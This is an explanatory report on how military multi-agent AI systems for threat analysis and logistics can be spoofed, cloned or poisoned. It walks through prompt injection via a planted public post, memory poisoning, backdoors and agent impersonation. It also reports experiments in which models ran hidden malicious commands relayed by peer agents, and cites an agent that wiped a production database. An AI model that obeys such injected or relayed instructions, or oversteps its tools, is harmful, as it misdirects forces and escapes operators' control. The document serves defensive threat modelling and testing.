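# Spoofing, cloning and poisoning of military multi-agent AI systems for threat analysis and logistics

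## Military agent systems and three ways to corrupt them

A military multi-agent system is a group of AI programs, or agents, that divide up staff work. One agent may read intelligence reports, another may estimate how much ammunition a brigade will fire, and another may look for trucks to carry it. Each agent's output changes what the others do. Armed forces want such systems mainly for speed. The best-known American case is the Maven Smart System, a data and AI platform for planning and targeting. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it in 2022 to do targeting work that had occupied 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003.

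Twenty people cannot check all the reports that 2,000 used to read, so they depend on the software to use sound reports from real senders. An adversary might impersonate an agent (spoofing), copy one (cloning), or corrupt the data it relies on (poisoning), and so change where troops or supplies are sent without using force.

### How an agent works

An agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce the next piece of text from what came before. A model by itself only writes text, so developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop with ordinary software. The software assembles an input from standing instructions (what the agent is for and what it must not do), the user's request, and a list of tools such as a database search or a route calculator. The model writes a next step, for instance a query to the stock database. The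 software runs the query, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of another step, or when the software reaches a limit on time or cost.

Most agents also need retrieval and memory. A model's training stopped at some date, so the model has no information about last night's patrols. With retrieval, the software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the input before the model answers. The model also retains nothing from one call to the next, so with memory, the software saves the agent's notes, summaries and plans and adds them to later inputs.

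The model receives the instructions, the request, the retrieved reports and the old notes as text in a single input. Developers train models to give the instructions priority, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees this, so a model can follow a sentence in a retrieved report as if it were an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it is the main reason an agent that reads documents is harder to protect than a database that stores them.

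### How a coordinator joins several agents

A coordinator is the agent or program that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and collects their results. Dividing the work keeps each model's input short and lets the designer give each agent only the tools and permissions its part requires. An agent delegates when it passes on a task together with some of its own permissions. Agents may also affect one another indirectly, through memory that several of them read and write.

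Suppose a commander asks whether an artillery battalion can support a river crossing for three days. The coordinator queries a stock agent, which finds 900 shells on hand. A forecasting agent predicts that the battalion will fire 250 a day, or 750 in all, so it needs no resupply. Then a threat agent reads new reports and writes that an enemy attack is likely. The forecasting agent raises its estimate to 400 a day, or 1,200 in all, which leaves the battalion 300 short. A transport agent proposes taking trucks from a neighbouring unit.

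The transport agent did not receive the intelligence reports. It received a shortfall of 300, which came from a firing rate, which came from one sentence by the threat agent. Any error in the original reports is still present at the end of the chain, where it looks like the result of a calculation.

### Threat analysis and supply

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write about decision-support systems, a wider class than agents, but their account illustrates the work that agents are meant to take over. The software takes in sensor reports, imagery, intelligence reports, weather, social media feeds and military chat, and links items that concern the same thing, which intelligence staffs call fusion. It then tailors its output to each user. An air defender gets a list of airborne objects that might be threats and the units able to intercept them, while a senior commander gets unusual patterns in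 the adversary's behaviour and suggested responses. Once a human approves a target, Maven can automatically send the target data and the fire order to an artillery unit, so a false item in the early stages may need only one approval to cause a physical effect.

Supply depends on just as many reports. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco break ammunition resupply for artillery into four steps. Staff first forecast demand from the pace of operations, the planned targets and the enemy situation. They then collect status reports in which each unit states its stocks, its consumption and its needs over the next 24 to 72hours. Next, they prepare an order, checking what is available along the supply chain. Finally, they plan the deliveries, matching vehicles and crews to routes that are passable and not under threat. Staff still do much of this by voice, email, chat and spreadsheet. *Beyond Targeting* proposes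 that Maven keep a draft order up to date as units fire and targets change, and that a live route map support replanning, the way parcel companies reschedule deliveries.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make clear that this design does not exist yet, and they think access to data scattered among small units is a bigger obstacle than writing the software. In the first of their steps, the ammunition forecast depends on planned targets and the enemy situation, so a corrupted threat assessment would also corrupt the supply plan, even if nobody touched a supply system.

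Software has helped to plan military transport for decades. The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART, reached US Transportation Command in 1991, around the start of Operation Desert Storm, after its developers had built a prototype in eight weeks. Planners used it to test whether a plan for moving forces from Europe to Saudi Arabia was feasible, and to revise the plan when circumstances changed. By one often-repeated estimate, DART had saved as much money by 1995 as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had spent on AI over the previous 30 years. Accounts of DART also mention "intelligent agents", but these were data-processing programs with no language model. False records could therefore have misled DART, but text hidden in a report could not have given it new instructions.

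### What is in use and what is planned

Maven is widely used. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that the platform had more than 50,000 users and had supported strikes on more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran. Cameron Stanley heads the Pentagon's AI office, so he was describing the success of his own programme. The office also runs the War Data Platform, which feeds logistics and personnel data to operational users. Neither Maven's reported scale nor the existence of the War Data Platform shows how much of the work language-model agents do, and Maven is much older than such agents.

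The clearest example of a planned multi-agent system is Agent Network, which the Pentagon unveiled on 25 June 2026. MeriTalk reported that its first uses would be military decision-making and predictive targeting, and that agents would be available over a common network so that units need not build separate tools. According to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department), the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners. The two contractors are Palantir, whose software underlies Maven, and Lumbra, which supplies software for orchestrating agents, roughly the coordinator's job.

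The word "launched" in that announcement refers to a programme under way and is no evidence of a finished system in daily use. When the Department of War first listed Agent Network in January, it described a project of development and experimentation, and the June release promised testing and evaluation "throughout development and fielding". The department also stresses that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself. This rule limits the damage that a malfunctioning agent can do alone, but it offers less protection against a corrupted agent, because the commander chooses among options that may all rest on the same false report.

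Other projects are at a similar stage or an earlier one. Stanley's testimony mentions a sustainment decision tool at Indo-Pacific Command and an "agentic warfighting" effort with European Command, both still in development. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), written by two employees of the contractor Scale AI, describes alerting agents that send a better sensor to check what a poor one has picked up, and planning agents that would run thousands of simulations overnight. Scale AI hopes to sell these systems, and much of the account is in the future tense. Army Cyber Command has gone further in practice. *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that its commander said in October 2026 that the command had mapped out a whole cyber protection team of agents with separate roles, and that for now a human checks all their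 work.

GenAI.mil, a far larger programme, is the department's general AI platform, open since December 2025 to service members, civilians and contractors for unclassified work. Google's Gemini came first, and ChatGPT and Grok followed on 31 August 2026. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* lists planning, logistics and supply-chain management among their intended uses. In March 2026 Google added a tool that lets staff build their own agents by describing them in ordinary language. Kelly (2026), a Google executive, presented it as an aid for unclassified tasks. Most of the published examples are office work, such as searching the US Code or drafting a report to Congress.

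Published counts of these agents vary widely. In April 2026 a research official put the number at 100,000, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Three weeks later Stanley's testimony gave "over 60,000". A Department of War release that same month gave "hundreds of thousands", as did CDAO (2026), Stanley's own office, in June. In July Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents. The highest count, over half a million, comes from Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, which supplies the tool for building them.

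The officials may have been counting different things, such as agents that someone built once, agents that staff have shared, or agents still in use. The user figures are also inconsistent. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes an official who put the total at 1.7 million in late September. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a larger number for a single week. For security, the totals matter less than what the agents do and whether they interact. An agent that tidies memos counts the same as one that reads equipment readiness data, and half a million separate agents form a multi-agent system only if their outputs affect one another.

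More agents may soon be used close to sensitive work. The official in Harper's report said the department would extend its frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks, and Stanley said it was studying how to map the workflows that involve agents. Stanley's office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, but its programmes continue, according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Public information may not keep pace. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts urged the Pentagon to publish more about the office, as it had in the past.

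The public record is even thinner outside the United States. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco name Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments with strategic and tactical systems. All of these use software and AI to sort intelligence from many sources, usually for targeting. They belong to the wider class of decision-support systems, but that does not mean any of them consists of language-model agents passing work to one another.

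### Spoofing, cloning and poisoning

Spoofing means faking the source of an agent, a message or a signal. In the river-crossing example, the forecasting agent receives a message under the stock agent's name with a false count of 1,900 shells, when the battalion has only 900. The forecasting agent subtracts correctly but finds no shortfall, so no trucks move. This happens because the system accepts the message without adequate proof of who sent it, not because a model malfunctions.

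Cloning means copying an agent's credentials, configuration or behaviour so that the duplicate can impersonate the agent or be studied. Credentials are the keys that other software uses to recognise an agent. An intruder who copies the transport agent's key can run a second transport agent and ask for convoy schedules, and the request will pass a key check because the key is genuine. Copying behaviour is slower but harder to detect. The adversary collects many of the agent's answers, trains a model to imitate them, and then tests false reports on that model, out of defenders' sight, to find one that would divert a convoy.

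A copied agent with wide access could reveal more than any stolen file. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom describes a hypothetical AI system that can read maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. Someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the system produces an assessment of vulnerabilities that no single document contained. An adversary with a copy of such an agent could obtain the same assessment.

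Poisoning means corrupting the data that a system learns from, retrieves or remembers, so that its later outputs are wrong. An adversary might plant several false reports of enemy preparations in the document store. The threat agent retrieves them, the forecast rises to 400 shells a day, and trucks leave the neighbouring unit, which the enemy actually plans to attack. An adversary can also insert false material while developers are training the model. This may create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

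One intrusion can combine spoofing, cloning and poisoning. A duplicate agent with a stolen key can send messages in the original's name and write false notes into shared memory, where they will keep misleading other agents after the defenders have cancelled the key. The three attacks are still worth distinguishing because they need different defences. Better proof of the sender would stop a spoofed stock message, but it would not stop a genuine agent from retrieving a false report from a genuine store.

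### Attack and ordinary error

Agents also go wrong without an adversary. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the status reports used in ammunition planning have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and an agent that reads a bad report will pass on a bad number. Models also hallucinate, producing false statements as fluently as true ones. An agent with tools can turn a mistake into an action. A technology founder quoted in Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) points to a company whose agent wiped a live production database.

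Some of this error may be impossible to remove from the model itself. A language model performs a limited number of operations for each token, the small unit of text that it reads or writes. Washington Technology reports an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, that a model cannot carry out a task requiring more computation than its available tokens allow, so whatever it writes will be partly a guess. Scheduling hundreds of deliveries could well be such a task. However, the argument applies to a model working alone. An agent can hand the schedule to a conventional planning program, a descendant of DART, and the risk is then that the model describes the problem to that program incorrectly.

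An attack and an error can produce the same output. The stock agent may report 1,900 shells because a clerk mistyped, because the model misread a table, or because an adversary forged the message. But attacks and errors follow different patterns. Suppose tests find a wrong figure in one report out of a hundred. If errors occur independently, the chance that five given reports are all wrong is one in ten billion, and a planner can cover the usual single error with a modest reserve. An adversary can choose which five reports will be wrong and on which day, and can make them all err in the same direction. The one-in-a-hundred rate was measured without interference, so it cannot be used to estimate this risk. Even in peacetime, errors may not be independent, because agents built on one model may well share its mistakes.

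Some methods of reducing errors also make a system easier to attack. When CDAO introduced GenAI.mil, it cited retrieval and grounding in Google Search as ways to reduce hallucination. This is reasonable, because a model is less likely to guess when the relevant page is in its input. But the answer then depends on the page, so whoever can write the page can influence the answer.

When a wrong number turns up, staff will seldom know at first whether an error or an attack caused it. For an error, they correct the record and perhaps adjust the agent, but after an attack they must also preserve the logs, cancel keys, and find out what else the intruder reached. To tell the two apart, they need to know how each agent normally behaves. A Pentagon intelligence security official told Washington Technology that tracking every agent's performance was already a major challenge and that governing all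 of them would be nearly impossible.

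## Mapping the system and stating the threat

Staff can only track the agents they know about, so assessing a multi-agent system begins with a map of every part and every way one part can influence another. An assessor can draw this map without knowing about any particular attack, and it can reveal connections nobody planned.

A hypothetical division headquarters runs seven agents on a classified network. The report reader, imagery analyst, movement tracker and threat assessor run on the same language model, which also accepts images. The supply planner, checker and coordinator run on other models. All seven write to a shared memory, and an officer approves every order before it goes out.

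| Agent | What it reads | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Report reader | Patrol reports, partner messages, public posts | Short summaries |
| Imagery analyst | Drone and satellite pictures | Descriptions of what they show |
| Movement tracker | Sightings with times and places | Tracks of enemy units |
| Threat assessor | Summaries, descriptions and tracks | A judgement of what the enemy will probably do |
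| Supply planner | The threat judgement and stock records | Forecasts and draft supply orders |
| Checker | Draft orders and shared memory | A pass or an objection |
| Coordinator | The officer's request and all results | Tasks for the other agents and a recommendation |

### Drawing the map

The assessor first lists every agent, model, data source, memory store, tool and person, with agents and models in separate columns. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, September 2026), a review of research on multi-agent security, defines a participant as anything that the others can address separately and whose output can affect theirs, whichever model it runs on. By this definition, the headquarters has four intelligence agents, although they share one model, and a backdoor in that model could affect all four. A program that calls a model three times to plan, criticise and revise is a single agent if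 no other agent can reach the steps in between.

Each agent then needs its own entry. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) sorts weaknesses into four layers that work well as a checklist: perception (what the agent takes in), "brain" (its reasoning and memory), action (its tools) and interaction (its exchanges with other agents). Of the 85 papers reviewed, 66% dealt with perception and under 5% with action. An assessor who fills in the checklist from published attacks will therefore have far more to write about misleading documents than about tools, although the supply planner's access to the order system may be the most dangerous item on the list. The list of people should include everyone, including contractors, who can change an agent's instructions, load a model or edit the memory.

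The next step is to draw arrows showing who can send messages, write to memory, delegate tasks and approve actions, with a separate arrow for each permission. In the headquarters, the report reader cannot message the supply planner, but it can write a note that the supply planner later reads. A diagram showing only messages would miss this route. A delegation arrow should also state which permissions go with the task and when they end. If the coordinator lends the supply planner access to a neighbouring division's stock records for one calculation, someone has to know whether that access is still open the next day.

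Each arrow on the system map that marks an approval needs a note of what the officer sees. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes screens that present a risky operation in harmless terms. "Update customer record" may stand for a direct change to a live database, and when one agent's work sets off another's, there may be no screen that shows the whole chain. Some requests also go through automatically if nobody answers in time, so an adversary can submit them when reviewers are away. Nguyen and colleagues generated their list of threats with AI and had a specialist check it. It can help analysts decide where to look, but it doesn't measure how often these problems occur.

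The assessor then marks every place where trust changes. Some are obvious, such as where a public post enters the report reader, a contractor delivers a new model, or an approved order goes to a transport unit. Others lie between agents inside the headquarters. When the report reader summarises an unverified post and saves the summary to shared memory, the threat assessor agent receives it as a note from a trusted agent, even though nobody has verified the post.

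At each of these places, the assessor writes down a testable property that must hold. "Every note in memory carries the source and reliability grade of the report behind it" is better than "The memory is secure" because a tester can find a note that breaks it. The headquarters might also require that public posts serve as background and never as the only basis for an order, and that the officer's screen show the observations behind an order next to the approve button.

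### From the adversary's position to the damage

Once the map is drawn, the assessor can describe an attack as a path across it. Yang and colleagues build their framework on this idea. Each path starts from the adversary's position, crosses one or more interfaces between agents, and ends in a failure of the system as a whole. They developed the framework after reviewing 197 works. For their main findings, they rely on the 115 that had passed peer review or gathered at least ten citations, and they use the other 82 mostly to show where the field is heading.

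An adversary can act from four positions. An external adversary controls content or services outside the system, such as a public channel that the headquarters collects from. A user-level adversary works through an authorised account, perhaps with a stolen password. A member adversary controls at least one of the agents. An infrastructure adversary controls something the agents share, such as the coordinator, the memory or the monitoring software.

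Adversaries in the same position can have different capabilities. One who can alter the imagery analyst's messages is less dangerous than one who can also write to memory under the analyst's name. Yang and colleagues therefore want a threat statement to also cover capabilities, persistence, and the property and people at risk. For the headquarters, one such statement might be: "An adversary who controls one public channel, and nothing inside the network, tries for a week to make the officer move trucks because of a false report." A claim that the system is safe means little without such a statement, because a defence that stops this adversary may not stop one who controls the memory.

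Yang and colleagues divide the middle of the path into six interfaces. Admission covers whatever enters the system, including new agents. Message transfer covers information passed between agents. State propagation occurs when something one agent has recorded later affects another, possibly days after the original message. Authority transfer and action covers delegation and the use of tools. Collective commitment turns separate outputs into one decision, for example through a vote. Detection and intervention covers monitoring, blocking and repair, which can protect only the parts of the system that defenders can observe and control.

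A path can end in any of seven failures, and often in several.

| Failure | What goes wrong | In the invented headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Influence spreads beyond the agent where it entered | A false note by the report reader alters the movement tracker's output |
| Independence | Agents that should supply separate evidence depend on one another or on a common source | Four intelligence agents repeat an error of their shared model |
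| Collective decision | An adversary changes a vote, consensus or other group decision | A corrupted imagery analyst persuades the others that an attack is coming |
| Trajectory and goal | Interaction redirects a protected objective past an authorised limit | A request to watch a bridge turns into a plan to reinforce it |
| Confidentiality | Protected information reaches someone not entitled to it | Truck routes appear in a summary for a partner force |
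| Authorisation | An instruction or permission takes effect outside its original purpose | Text from a public post leads to a truck order |
| Availability | An attack on one path blocks resources that other agents need | Endless queries to the stock database leave the supply planner waiting |

The evidence behind these categories is uneven. Yang and colleagues found many studies of spreading influence and manipulated group decisions, but little direct evidence on redirected goals. For availability, they found direct evidence in only one attack, CORBA, in which agents pass blocking behaviour to one another. The shortage of published attacks on goals and availability is not evidence of safety, and it means that both areas need more testing on the actual system.

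### One false post, from entry to consequence

Suppose the adversary in the threat statement posts a false report of enemy armour moving towards a northern bridge and includes a sentence worded to make an AI system treat the sighting as confirmed. The post enters the system (admission) because its channel is on the permitted list and the import filter, which checks for malicious software, finds none.

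The report reader sends the threat assessor one line saying that armour is confirmed to be moving north, but omits that the source is a public post (message transfer). It also saves the line to shared memory, where it remains after the message has been handled (state propagation). The movement tracker reads the saved line and extends an old track towards the bridge. The imagery analyst also reads it and describes a blurred column of vehicles as armour.

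The coordinator's rule is to treat a threat as established when three intelligence agents report it, and all four now do (collective commitment). The supply planner drafts an order to take 40 trucks from the southern brigade. The checker finds the draft consistent with the shared memory. The officer sees a request to reposition trucks for the northern defence, apparently supported by four agents, and approves it (authority transfer and action). The monitoring software looks for unknown senders and forbidden tool calls, and finds none.

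In the framework's terms, containment failed first, then independence, then the collective decision. Authorisation also failed, because the headquarters admitted the post as background and it became the only basis for an order. Each step passed its own check, so the violation is visible only to someone who traces the post's source and permitted use from start to finish. Yang and colleagues describe the same pattern in control-flow hijacking, an attack in which outside content passes through trusted agents to one that can write code or send email.

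The trace also shows that a single repair may fail, because a defence has to close every route to the protected decision. If the headquarters requires every message to name its source but leaves the memory unchanged, the threat assessor will get a properly labelled summary, but the movement tracker and imagery analyst will still read the unlabelled note.

No published experiment has shown this whole sequence in a military system. Yang and colleagues assembled their account of how failures combine from separate studies, and they express a similar reservation about it. The trace is best treated as a hypothesis to test on a copy of the system.

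### Removing the interaction

A single agent might also have sent the trucks north. If so, the shared memory did not cause the failure, and redesigning it would waste effort. Yang and colleagues propose testing this by removing the interaction, repeating the attack, and checking whether the failure persists, shrinks or disappears.

Suppose a tester plants the post in 100 simulated runs and the trucks move in 60 of them. The tester then repeats the runs but lets each intelligence agent read only its own notes. If the trucks still move in about 60 runs, the failure was "inherited", meaning the shared notes made no material difference. If the figure drops to 20, sharing amplified a weakness that already existed. If it drops to zero, the failure was "composition-induced" and appeared only when the agents worked from one another's notes.

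A result of 60 would rule out only the shared notes as a cause. The message from the report reader to the threat assessor might still matter, and to test that, the tester needs a separate run in which one agent reads the post and makes the judgement itself. The tester also needs runs without the post. If the trucks move wrongly in 5 of 100 such runs, the attack has added 55 percentage points. Results also vary by chance, because a model can give different answers to the same input. With 100 runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so chance could easily explain a drop from 60 to 55 but not a drop to 20.

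Cutting a connection can have side effects. If the tester deletes the whole memory, the supply planner loses its stock figures and the trucks may stay put for that reason alone. Yang and colleagues advise changing one feature of the arrangement at a time where possible, and reporting whatever else changed with it. They list eight such features:

- who can communicate with whom
- what context a message keeps
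- which agents take part
- how they combine results
- where they store information
- who may join
- who holds permissions
- who monitors the system

Some failures, called "structurally multi-agent", can occur only when agents interact. For example, when two corrupted agents collude to swing a vote, separating them also removes the vote. The tester instead keeps the vote and varies something within it, such as the number of corrupted voters. For attacks that split a harmful instruction into harmless-looking pieces, the tester compares each piece alone with all of them together. Yang and colleagues cite *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks* as an experiment that made this comparison.

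The test can also show that interaction helps. If removing the checker raised the figure from 60 to 80, the checker would be preventing some of the damage, though far from all of it. In either case, the headquarters can use the result to decide what to repair. If the failure is inherited, it needs a more resistant threat assessor or stricter handling of public posts. If the failure is amplified or composition-induced, it also needs to change the connection, because the system could fail even if every agent passed its own tests. Few published evaluations make this comparison, so a vendor's report of a successful attack or defence in a multi-agent system may not establish the cause.

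### OWASP and ATLAS

The map covers only one system, so an assessor also needs to know which attacks others have found. Two public catalogues help. OWASP (2025), a volunteer organisation that publishes software security guidance, released the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Its website still showed this edition in August 2026, alongside a separate list for language models. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) also announced version 1.1 of a companion taxonomy of threats and mitigations.

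*ATLAS* (2026) is a larger database from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. It divides an intrusion into 16 tactics, which are the adversary's aims at different stages, such as reconnaissance, lateral movement and impact. Each tactic includes techniques, the specific ways to achieve it. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the database now has monthly releases, and that the phase of work that ended in April 2026 added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

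For the false post, OWASP's list covers interactions between agents and people well. It has entries for memory and context poisoning, cascading failures, and polished explanations that lead a human to approve a harmful action. Another entry covers insecure communication between agents, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* connects with unauthenticated messages and spoofing. In a design meeting, an assessor can check each arrow on the map against the ten entries.

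ATLAS describes the adversary's own work in more detail, including preparation. An adversary may learn an agent's configuration by asking the agent which tools it has, or may find keys in its configuration files. MITRE also distinguishes a poisoned tool from a sound one that retrieves malicious data. In the headquarters, the software that collects public posts works as intended, so replacing it would not help.

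The two catalogues also present their evidence differently. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the listed risks "are not theoretical", but their post gives examples for only six of the ten, and none for insecure communication between agents or cascading failures, the two entries most relevant to multi-agent systems. ATLAS labels each technique by the strength of its evidence. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" as shown in research, "demonstrated" as effective in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" as used by an adversary in a real incident. The July 2026 release labels tool poisoning "realized", and memory poisoning and tampering with an agent's configuration "demonstrated".

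These labels are useful for setting ordinary priorities but less useful to a military assessor. A state that had poisoned a military agent's memory would have strong reason to hide it, and so might the victim. An attack labelled "demonstrated" is therefore enough to justify a defence.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure how much such catalogues cover. They scored 16 frameworks against 193 multi-agent threats, and OWASP's agentic work came first with 65.3%. It led for the design phase, while a toolkit from CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, led for development and operation. The frameworks scored poorly on data leakage and on non-determinism, the tendency of agents to plan differently on identical inputs. The ranking is more useful than the percentage, because Nguyen and colleagues also write that no framework covers a majority of any category. That is hard to reconcile with 65.3% overall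 unless the figure is a share of the maximum score. On their three-point scale, it would then be an average of about 1.96, just under 2, which they set as the minimum to expect.

An assessor can also use ATLAS to choose what to protect first. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports that MITRE mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that acts without continuous supervision, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques on which adversaries relied. If most of the paths drawn for the headquarters run through shared memory, the assessor should protect shared memory first.

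### Classified and disconnected networks

Some of these techniques fail on a network without an internet connection. In one ATLAS technique, malicious software receives commands through the web page of a public AI assistant. In another, a hidden image request carries private data to an outside server. The headquarters should still check the map for outside connections, because "disconnected" networks often have a gateway for reports, and the invented network admits public posts.

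Other techniques arrive with the software. In a rug pull, as MITRE calls it, an adversary publishes a sound component, waits for people to adopt it, and then issues a malicious update. MITRE notes that buyers tend to scrutinise a component most closely when they first consider it. A disconnected headquarters that imports updates in batches may likewise be tempted to check them less closely than the original component. Removing the malicious component from the public registry does not repair the copies already installed. A connected organisation might receive a warning within hours, but the headquarters would keep using its copy until someone brought in the warning and a replacement.

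Copies of the catalogues also go out of date behind the gateway. An October 2025 copy of ATLAS has 15 tactics and 66 techniques. It lacks the additions made in 2026, so the threat statement should name the release used. More frequent imports would help, but both catalogues draw mainly on what organisations are willing to publish. The 16 companies that Cunningham and Dotter thank for contributions include five banks and one large defence contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton.

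The assessor has to supply the rest from knowledge of the unit. A general catalogue cannot specify which partner forces may see which truck routes, or whether a summary of several secret reports needs a higher classification than any of them. It also cannot specify what the agents should do when the link to higher headquarters fails and the newest enemy positions in shared memory are twelve hours old. An adversary who can jam that link could make a report that was accurate when written misleading by delaying its update.

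## Checking that each agent is genuine

The map of the headquarters shows what each agent may read, send and order, but those limits give no protection if an adversary can act under an agent's name. An agent is a running program, and another program can use the same name and write in the same style. Because an impostor program cannot guess a long secret key, most defences tie each agent to a key and check it when the agent joins the system, sends a message or asks to do something.

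### Faking the sender

The simplest way to impersonate an agent is to claim to be that agent. For example, a message from a partner force might falsely claim that it comes from the coordinator and that the officer has already approved a truck order. Ordinary software can check each message's sender and label the message with it, but the supply planner's model still reads both the label and the false claim, and may act on either. The order system should therefore require its own proof of the officer's approval, whatever the model concludes.

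An adversary with access to the network can interfere with real messages instead. Changing one word in an order could send trucks to the southern brigade when the northern one needs them. The adversary could also record Tuesday's order to deliver fuel and send it again on Thursday, after the unit has moved. This replay is hard to spot because every word is genuine. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), produced with cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, includes altered, replayed and spoofed messages among the risks.

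Some agents choose their partners while they run. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its name, skills and address. Other agents read the card and decide whether to send that agent a task. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes A2A as a replacement for a single central coordinator. An adversary who published a card for a false route planner could collect the destinations of convoys that needed routes.

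The false card would not have to copy an existing name. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that models more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. The same may well be true of agents, in which case an adversary's agent could be given the task because its card promises the fastest and safest routes. Checking that the card is authentic would not prevent this, because the adversary really did issue it. The headquarters also needs a list of who may offer routes.

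The agencies use the word "squatting" for publishing a malicious tool or agent under a familiar name or one very like it. If a technician in a hurry installs the wrong package, the system then treats the impostor as legitimate. Checking the name at installation does not protect against a later malicious update. Hatami and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a tool server, after an update, secretly copied all the email it handled to an attacker.

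In an impersonation attack, an adversary poses as a member of the system. This differs from faking sensor readings or ship positions, which adversaries can also do to give the system false information about the world.

### Why a model may obey another agent

A model may carry out a request from another agent that it would refuse from a person. The best-known evidence comes from *The Dark Side of LLMs* by Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025). They built small test systems in which a model could run commands on a computer, and checked whether 17 models would install malicious software on it.

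In the direct test, an agent received the text of a document containing the malicious command, with instructions to judge whether any part was malicious and to run the command if it was safe. Seven of the 17 models (41.2%) ran it. In the retrieval test, a stored document hid the command in tiny white letters on a white background, and the agent received an ordinary question. Nine models (52.9%) ran the command while looking up the answer. In the last test, one agent read the poisoned document and passed the request to a second agent, which controlled the computer. Fourteen models (82.4%) complied, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Opus, which had refused in both earlier tests.

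Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as trustworthy because safety training concentrates on requests from people. This is plausible, since models learn to refuse largely from examples in which a person asks for something harmful, and developers often instruct agents to complete whatever tasks other agents send. The second agent in the experiment had standing instructions to do so.

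The sender, the wording and the request to look for malicious content all changed between tests, so the experiment doesn't isolate trust between agents, although the paper claims it does. In the direct test, the model was explicitly asked to look for malicious content, which probably made it more suspicious. The hidden text in the document used odd spelling and demanded immediate action, both warning signs. The second agent received the bare command, at least in the example printed in a later version of the paper, and that looks more like routine technical work. A cleaner experiment would send one agent the identical command twice, once from a person and once from another agent.

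Two models also went against the pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the command in the direct and retrieval tests but not when it came from the other agent, and Qwen3 30B ran it when it came from the document but not when it came from the agent.

The percentages are shares of models, each tried with essentially one malicious command, so they do not measure the chance that a particular request will succeed. The 41.2% is also uncertain, because the paper's tables disagree on whether six or seven models failed the direct test, and six would make it 35.3%. In the later version, Lupinacci and colleagues tried six prompts on each of 18 models and counted a model as vulnerable if any of the six worked. The last column below comes from counting the individual successes in that version's tables.

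| Route of the command | Original: share of 17 models | Later version: share of 18 models | Later version: share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 41.2% | 94.4% | about 74% |
| Retrieved document | 52.9% | 83.3% | about 58% |
| Request from another agent | 82.4% | 100% | about 82% |

Requests from another agent are highest in every column, so the central finding still holds. But when each attempt counts separately, the gap between direct requests and requests from an agent shrinks from 41 percentage points to about 8, and the order of the other two routes reverses. The later version also shows that a single trial proves little, because Claude 4 Sonnet, the only model to resist everything in the original, then ran the command for another agent in four out of six attempts. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't predict how a model installed today would behave.

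For the headquarters, how the attack worked matters more than its success rate. The agent that passed on the command had read a bad document, but it was a genuine member of the system, so an identity check would have approved it.

Restricting the tool helped in one case. Lupinacci and colleagues gave three models a tool meant only for testing whether another computer responds. The direct and retrieval attacks still succeeded. But when the request came through another agent, the second agent passed only the computer's address to the tool and left out the malicious part. This protection disappeared when they used a more flexible program that could start other commands. The supply planner's order tool should therefore accept only a unit, an item, a quantity and a destination, each in a fixed field.

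### Changing messages between agents

An adversary on the network can change the messages an agent receives, without having to deceive a genuine agent with a document. He, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, with an adversary who could read and change only the messages going to one agent. The adversary knew the group's task, but not how the agents were connected or which models they used.

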